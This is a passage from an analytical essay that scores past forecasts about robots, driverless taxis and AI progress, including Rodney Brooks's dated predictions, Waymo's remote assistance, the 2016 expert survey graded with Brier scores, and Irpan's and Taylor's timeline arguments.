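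In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, Brooks predicts that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He later added that it could improve markedly and still be pathetic. He expects successful robots to have wheels and either simple grippers or suction cups, and he expects companies to keep calling them humanoids. Physical Intelligence's wheeled robots with two-finger grippers already resemble that description.

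### Falling robots

Brooks also objected to humanoids on safety grounds. A walking humanoid uses powerful motors to correct its balance, and if it falls anyway, its fast-moving metal legs can injure someone. Doubling every length of a half-sized robot, which people may feel safe around, multiplies its volume, and so its mass, by 8, so its limbs carry 8 times as much energy at the same speed.

A simple fall is even worse than this calculation suggests. The energy that a falling body releases is

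E = mgh

where m is its mass, g is gravity and h is how far its center of mass drops. If the mass is 8 times as great and the drop is twice as far, the energy is 16 times as great. Real robots are not exact enlargements of each other, and makers can use lighter materials, but a light robot can carry less and cannot support an elderly person. Brooks advises people to stay at least three meters from a full-sized humanoid that is walking. He was once much too close to a Digit when it fell.

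Someone writing for Digit's maker replied in the comments that factories already separate many industrial robots from people, so a humanoid can do useful work behind a barrier. The company considered 24 months a conservative estimate for a version that could safely work outside it. Brooks told the commenter not to hold their breath. The 24 months end in autumn 2027, so the disagreement is still open. For now, the need for a barrier undermines the main argument for humanoids, which is that they can work in places designed for people without changing them.

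### Four robot predictions

In January 2018 Brooks had published dated predictions for several household and delivery robots, mostly in the form of the earliest year in which something could happen. He reviewed them in January 2026 and again later that year in Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*:

| Robot | Earliest date he gave in 2018 | His verdict in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous hands that anyone can buy | 2030 | suction grippers have improved a lot, jointed hands very slowly |
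| Gets around almost any US home, with steps and clutter | 2026 in a laboratory, 2030 as a product | no demonstration yet |
| Gives an elderly person physical help with several tasks | 2028 | no reliable demonstration of even one task |
| Carries a package from a vehicle to inside the front door | 2025 in a laboratory, 2028 in use | no plausible demonstration |

He called the elder care and delivery predictions early, since he saw no chance of either robot being in use by 2028.

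The evidence mostly supports Brooks on homes and elder care. Physical Intelligence's robots worked in unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms, but they moved on wheels, so they could not have climbed even one step. Four-legged robots can climb stairs, though Brooks excludes the small ones because they can't do household work and their quick legs are unsafe around children. To help someone out of bed, a robot must control its force carefully and not fall, the two problems he emphasizes most.

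His verdict on delivery is harsher than the evidence supports. In 2025 the Swiss company Rivr began a supervised trial in Austin of a robot on wheeled legs that could climb steps and bring parcels from a van to the door. It fell short of his definition because it did not open the door and put the parcel inside, but it did part of the job on real streets. He may still be right that no robot meeting his definition will be in regular use before 2028.

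### Waymo and its remote helpers

Driverless taxis have spread much further than any humanoid robot. Driving is easier for a machine in one important way, because a car has to avoid touching anything except the road. Brooks points out that a car has only three main controls, for steering, power and braking, while a humanoid with jointed fingers has around 80 joints.

Waymo, Google's sister company, was giving more than half a million rides a week by November 2026. Fortune reported that month on Waymo's comparison of its cars with human drivers. Over more than 270 million driverless miles through June, the cars were in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

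The company made the comparison itself, but a difference this large over so many miles is strong evidence that its cars injure fewer people. The evidence on deaths is weaker because, at the American average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused only about three over that distance, too few for a reliable comparison.

In 2018 Brooks expected that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service that let passengers choose their pickup and destination freely before 2032. By January 2025 he accepted that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like such a service. But he objected that it was not what companies had promised, because people were helping the cars. The helpers he counted were agents who talk to passengers, remote staff who tell a confused car what to do, and gig workers who are paid about $20 for jobs such as closing a door a passenger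 left open.

A power failure in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 made this help visible. Waymo's cars stopped at intersections with dark traffic lights, filling some of them. In a statement that Brooks quotes, Waymo said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late. Waymo promised an update to let cars proceed "more decisively" in an outage.

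Brooks concluded that Waymo had too few people on duty and had kept using a feature meant for early testing after its service had grown large. He also thinks that the rate of human intervention will determine whether driverless taxis make money. The calculation for laundry robots applies here too, but the outage shows that one person can look after many machines only if they rarely need help at the same time.

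Waymo has long said that its remote staff answer questions and don't drive the cars. In February 2026 it told a US senator that about 70 of these agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. With more than 40 cars per agent, people can't be secretly driving most of them. But the ratio doesn't measure how often the cars ask for help. Brooks says people believe this happens every few miles, but he gives no evidence.

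Waymo has had more trouble on freeways than its overall safety record suggests. According to Brooks, it withdrew its cars from freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents. It later returned, but on November 11 California barred its driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It paused driverless freeway rides across the country but continued its service on city streets.

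The closure and the power failure resemble KataGo's defeats at Go because copies of the same program have the same weaknesses. A situation that one car handles badly can cause the same failure in every other car that encounters it. Human drivers cause more injuries per mile, but they seldom all make the same mistake on the same day.

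## How the forecasts and the critics have been scored

Brooks can check his predictions about robots and driverless taxis because he gave them dates. Most other critics gave no dates, so judging them means comparing their arguments with what happened. It also helps to know what other researchers expected at the time, which a survey measured in May and June 2016, soon after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

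### What researchers expected in 2016

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed people who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. They received 352 responses, from 21% of the people they contacted. Random groups of at least 24 respondents estimated when each of 32 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Adding the median estimates to mid-2016 gives these dates for eight of the tasks:

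| Task | Median date | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing store employee | 2022 | not shown |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 2022 | not shown, though a program outranked 99.8% of players in 2019 |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 2024 | not shown |
| Beat professional game testers at all Atari games | 2025 | 2020, on the standard 57 games |
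| Write a high school history essay that earns high marks | 2026 | about 2023 |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 2028 | 2026, judging by a half marathon |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2050 | 2025 |
| Routinely prove publishable theorems, and choose which to prove | 2059 | partly |

The largest errors were in mathematics. The researchers expected robots to fold laundry 28 years before a program could match the best students at the Putnam, a very hard contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, but the Putnam milestone was reached first. In 2025 a language model from DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's exam, on which the best student had scored 90. By late 2026 AI had also solved some famous open problems, such as the cycle double cover conjecture. People had posed those problems, so these solutions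 don't show that a program can choose its own theorems as well as prove them, but the forecast of 2059 for that already looks much too late.

The researchers were too optimistic about robots' hands. The laundry robot in San Francisco does paid work, but it needs help about 8% of the time, and nobody has shown that it works as fast as a store employee. The researchers were slightly too pessimistic about robots' legs. The robot that won Beijing's half marathon in 2026 ran at a pace that would cover 5 kilometers in just under 12 minutes, faster than the human road record of 12:49.

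The forecasting errors don't divide neatly into physical and mental tasks. StarCraft needs no body, yet its forecast date passed without a clear success. DeepMind stopped working on the game after its 2019 program, so the missing result may reflect a lack of interest rather than ability. Lack of interest may also explain the LEGO result, but it is a poor explanation for laundry, which several companies have been trying hard to automate.

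The skeptics had complained about how much practice the game programs needed. One question addressing this was when a program would beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players had played. Grace and colleagues estimated that Lee Sedol had played about 50,000. The median forecast was 2034, and no program is known to have done this yet.

Three more years of progress did not change the researchers' view of which tasks were hard. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that repeated some of the questions. The median respondent saw a 55% chance that robots would fold laundry within ten years and a 5% chance that a program would do well at the Putnam. Only 16 people answered about laundry and 27 about the Putnam.

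The 2016 forecasts of general ability are harder to trust than those for single tasks. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that within 45 years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Other respondents, asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, gave a combined answer of 122 years. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so that date should not be 77 years later. Forecasts also differed greatly by where respondents had been undergraduates. Those who had studied in Asia expected machines to surpass people at every task in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74.

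### A score for the survey

Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, checked all 32 tasks in February 2023. He graded the forecasts with the Brier score:

B = average of (p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A 10% forecast adds 0.81 to the total if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

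The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored about 0.27 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task 1.5 times sooner. Levermore concluded that they had done fairly well. By his count, ten of the tasks had been achieved, and the forecasts implied about nine.

The researchers were good at predicting how many tasks AI would be able to do, but their score is weak evidence that they knew which ones. Someone who gave all 32 tasks the same 28% chance, which also adds up to about nine tasks, would have scored 0.216. Levermore's method was somewhat unfair to the researchers because he rounded their probabilities down. If they gave a task a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, he used 10% as their forecast for five and a half years.

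The individual misses are more informative than the average. Four tasks that the researchers had given at least a 50% chance had not happened, and all four involved games or robots: StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and laundry. Six tasks that counted as 10% chances had happened, and five of them involved language or code, such as transcribing speech, writing simple Python programs and answering open-ended questions.

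Some verdicts depend on the judge. Levermore marked the Atari task as unmet, although Agent57 had beaten the human benchmark on all 57 standard games three years earlier. Atari's console had hundreds of other games, so a strict reading of "all" could justify his verdict. He also marked the school essay as unmet. In the discussion under *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a reader gave a GPT-3.5 essay "a 5 - maybe a 6", and Levermore said he thought the newer GPT-4 would pass.

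The wording of the questions also affected the answers. When asked for the year in which AI would have an even chance of writing a top 40 song, respondents gave a median answer of ten years away. When asked for the probability of this within ten years, they gave a median of 27.5%. An error of a few years in a single forecast may therefore mean little, but wording can't account for an error of 25 years on the Putnam.

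### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox dates from 1988, when the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily play checkers or do well on intelligence tests, but could not see and move as well as a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been getting better at seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills feel effortless to people even though they are very complicated. Abstract reasoning is much newer, and people find it hard partly because evolution has had little time to improve it.

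The Putnam and laundry results fit Moravec's observation well. Brooks made the same point in 2018, when he wrote beside one of his predictions that "What is easy for humans is still very, very hard for robots." The survey's respondents, answering nearly thirty years after Moravec made his observation, had expected machines to manage the laundry task before the Putnam.

The supply of examples and rewards predicts the order in which machines acquired skills better than the evolutionary age of those skills does. Recognizing objects and running are both ancient abilities, yet recognizing objects in photographs was one of deep learning's first great successes, and robots can now outrun people. Developers had millions of labeled photographs for the first and simulators with a simple reward for the second. They had no comparable source of practice for robot hands. For mathematics, they had a huge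 written record and answers that a program could check.

The list that AI Impacts compiled in 2019 gave two examples of lack of progress, citing Brooks on robot arms and Jordan on open-ended question answering. Both problems had remained unsolved after decades of work, so it was hard to predict from their history which would be solved first. Levermore counted open-ended factual questions as solved by February 2023, while robot arms still need occasional help with laundry.

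AI Impacts classed this as an "outside view" argument, which reasons from similar cases without examining how current methods work. Brooks had made another such argument in 2018, pointing out that Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916 and nobody detected them until 2015. He suspected that human-level AI was a harder problem and would take hundreds of years. It is too early to say he was wrong, but the same argument would have been just as persuasive about question answering a few years before language models could do it.

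### Brooks's annual scorecard

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. Brooks uses three labels:

- NET 2030 means that something will happen no earlier than 2030.
- BY 2030 means that it will have happened by 2030.
- NIML means "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050.

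When a date passes, he marks the prediction as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. He has never changed the original wording. Several of the predictions were about deep learning:

| Prediction | Date |
|---|---|
| The technical press starts reporting the limits of deep learning and of "reinforcement learning of game play" | by 2018 |
| The popular press starts running stories that the era of deep learning is over | by 2020 |
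| Investors realize that a company needs more than "X + Deep Learning" | no earlier than 2021 |
| People generally agree on a "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | no earlier than 2023, by 2027 |

The prediction about the technical press came true easily. Irpan's essay and Kurenkov's piece in The Gradient, both from 2018, were about those limits. But the predictions about the press concern only what journalists would write, so stories announcing the end of deep learning could appear even if it wasn't ending. GPT-3 came out in 2020, the year by which those stories were predicted to start.

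A "no earlier than" date also carries little risk for a skeptic. If Brooks says something won't happen before 2028, he is right if it happens in 2028, in 2060 or never. Someone who wrote "no earlier than 2040" beside every hard problem would go years without a mistake and would tell readers very little. Brooks seems aware of this. In mid-2026 he expected to mark his predictions about people on Mars as "having been not wrong", although he now thinks they were wildly optimistic. He also gives no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for him.

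Two years after making his predictions, Brooks (2020) reported in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* that none of them had yet turned out too pessimistic. This was a weak test, because so many of his "no earlier than" dates were still in the future.

Brooks's dates look better when compared with what other people were promising. Brooks (2025) reproduces a chart of predictions about fully self-driving cars that major executives had made by 2017, and every prediction whose date had passed had failed. He also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Hinton thought deep learning would obviously surpass them within five years, but hospitals still need them. Anyone choosing a career or an investment based on these promises would have done better to listen to Brooks.

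In the same review, he wrote that AI was not about to eliminate coding as a job or replace scientists. These broader claims are harder to grade. Both jobs still exist, but now that models can finish day-long software tasks, the work has changed faster than his readers might have expected.

### Whether language models were "beyond deep learning"

Brooks counts his prediction of a "next big thing" as a success. Language models became that thing in 2023, the earliest year in his forecast. He had also said that someone must already have published papers about it, and Google's paper on the transformer had appeared in June 2017. He admits he was lucky with the year and had no idea it would be language models. At the start of 2023, he still thought it might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

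But language models are deep learning systems. In his own short history of the field, Brooks traces a single line of development from the model neurons of 1943 through the deep networks of 2012 to today's language models.

Brooks would have to argue that he meant a new center of attention, not a new technology. New Savanna (2022), a blog that has followed the scorecard, offers some support for this, quoting him as describing something "to replace Deep Learning, as the go to hot topic in AI". That was before ChatGPT, so he did not invent this reading afterward to save the prediction. By 2024, he was again calling it the next big thing "beyond deep learning" (quoted in New Savanna, *Rodney Brooks' most recent views on LLMs*, 2024).

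The other predictions in the group suggest a stricter reading. They describe a technology reaching its limits, the press declaring its era over and investors asking for something more. Instead, one kind of deep learning became far more successful, and investors put enormous sums into it. The prediction has not come true on the stricter reading, although it has until the end of 2027. Brooks was right about the timing on the looser reading, but readers who took the group as a warning about deep learning would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

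He also warned that another AI winter, a collapse of interest and funding, might be "just around the corner" (quoted in Hiltzik, 2024, *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*). Nearly three years later, it has not come. In *Review of past predictions*, Marcus graded his forecasts about the technical limits of language models as largely correct but called himself "flat out wrong about investors". He had doubted that OpenAI would raise another large round of funding, and it then did so at a valuation of over $150 billion.

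### "Hemming and hawing"

In January 2025 Brooks added a category to his scorecard called "hemming and hawing", for developments that appear to have arrived much sooner than he expected but in his view are not what companies had promised. His main example is Waymo. He had not expected a taxi service of its kind before 2032, but its cars get help from remote staff.

Companies had promised cars that needed no help from remote staff. But Brooks's 2018 prediction did not mention such staff, and the new category lets him avoid recording a miss.

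Brooks later applied a looser standard to a related prediction, that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. In mid-2026 he decided to count services with remote helpers toward the 50, because the world had "changed out from under me". He then declared the prediction correct 18 months early, since Waymo was aiming for only ten cities by the end of the year. He is probably right, but by the same looser standard his 2032 prediction has already failed.

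Brooks is sometimes strict with himself. He predicted that by 2025 people would be using a conversational agent that kept track of long-term context and did not fall into obvious patterns. In January 2026 he called this too optimistic, saying that language models still needed some kind of lasting memory. ChatGPT had been saving information from earlier conversations since 2024, so another judge might have given him at least partial credit.

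### Irpan's three forecasts

Irpan has published dates for artificial general intelligence, which he defines as a system that matches or exceeds people at almost all economically valuable work, meaning 95% or more. Unlike Brooks, he gives probabilities:

| Date of forecast | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2045 | 2050 | 2070 |
| August 2020 | 2035 | 2045 | 2070 |
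| January 2024 | 2028 | 2045 | 2070 |

Even in 2015, Irpan was more optimistic than the researchers in the 2016 survey, whose combined forecast reached 50% in 2061. The definitions differ, since the survey asked about every task and Irpan's forecast covered 95% of valuable work. Still, Irpan, who wrote the best-known essay on the failures of deep reinforcement learning, never thought general intelligence was centuries away.

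In 2020 he moved his dates earlier because he now expected more from computing power, better software tools and learning from unlabeled data, the approach behind GPT-3. Readers found it odd that the new forecast gave general intelligence a 10% chance of arriving in the next 15 years and a 40% chance in the ten years after that, as if he had some reason to expect a breakthrough soon after 2035.

Irpan's 2024 forecast is smoother, with a 25% chance by 2035. He raised the probability of an early arrival mainly because language models had improved so much as developers made them larger. Over nine years, his 10% date moved by 17 years, while his median moved by only five.

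### The argument about motives

Some people thought the forecasts revealed more about the forecasters' interests than about AI. In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published an essay that called short timelines (estimates that human-level AI will arrive soon) a scam.

Taylor argued that people who promise quick results attract more money. In 2009 the founder of the Human Brain Project predicted that it would simulate a human brain within ten years. The project won 1.3 billion euros in European funding, and by 2013 many scientists considered it a failure. Taylor also thought the field punished its critics. AI researchers shunned the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus after he attacked their methods in 1965, and she saw a milder version of this in the replies to Marcus, many of which objected to his manner or his claims to have had ideas first.

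In the essay, Taylor left most of the technical case to Marcus, but she gave some numbers elsewhere. She was 99% confident that the number of lifetimes of experience needed to train a human-level system would be more than 10,000 times the number of Go games AlphaZero had played. AlphaZero played 21 million games, so her claim implies more than 210 billion lifetimes, which exceeds the number of people who have ever lived. She reasoned that acting sensibly in the world over a month is much harder to learn than a single game. One critic put the probability nearer 50% and asked what the figure was based on. Language models have since acquired many abilities from text that people had already written, and a comparison with self-play leaves out this source of experience.

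Other critics answered that the field was biased toward caution instead. Hinton, LeCun, Bengio and Brooks had all said in public that human-level AI was far away, and LeCun had said that AlphaGo was not significant progress toward general intelligence. Researchers who remembered earlier AI winters had a motive to sound cautious, because they could lose credibility and then funding if they made exaggerated promises. A company could also raise plenty of money by promising useful narrow products, without mentioning general intelligence. Others objected to the word "scam", which implies that people knowingly misled their audience.

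These replies show that people on both sides had something to gain, but not that short timelines were correct. Taylor could dismiss bold forecasts by pointing to what the forecasters had to gain, and her critics could dismiss cautious ones the same way, so the argument could not settle when anything would happen.

Six years later, one participant in the discussion admitted having been much too pessimistic about AI's practical and economic effects. The participant wrote that the people promoting AI in 2019 had been right that it was more important than most people realized, even though they had often argued for it badly.
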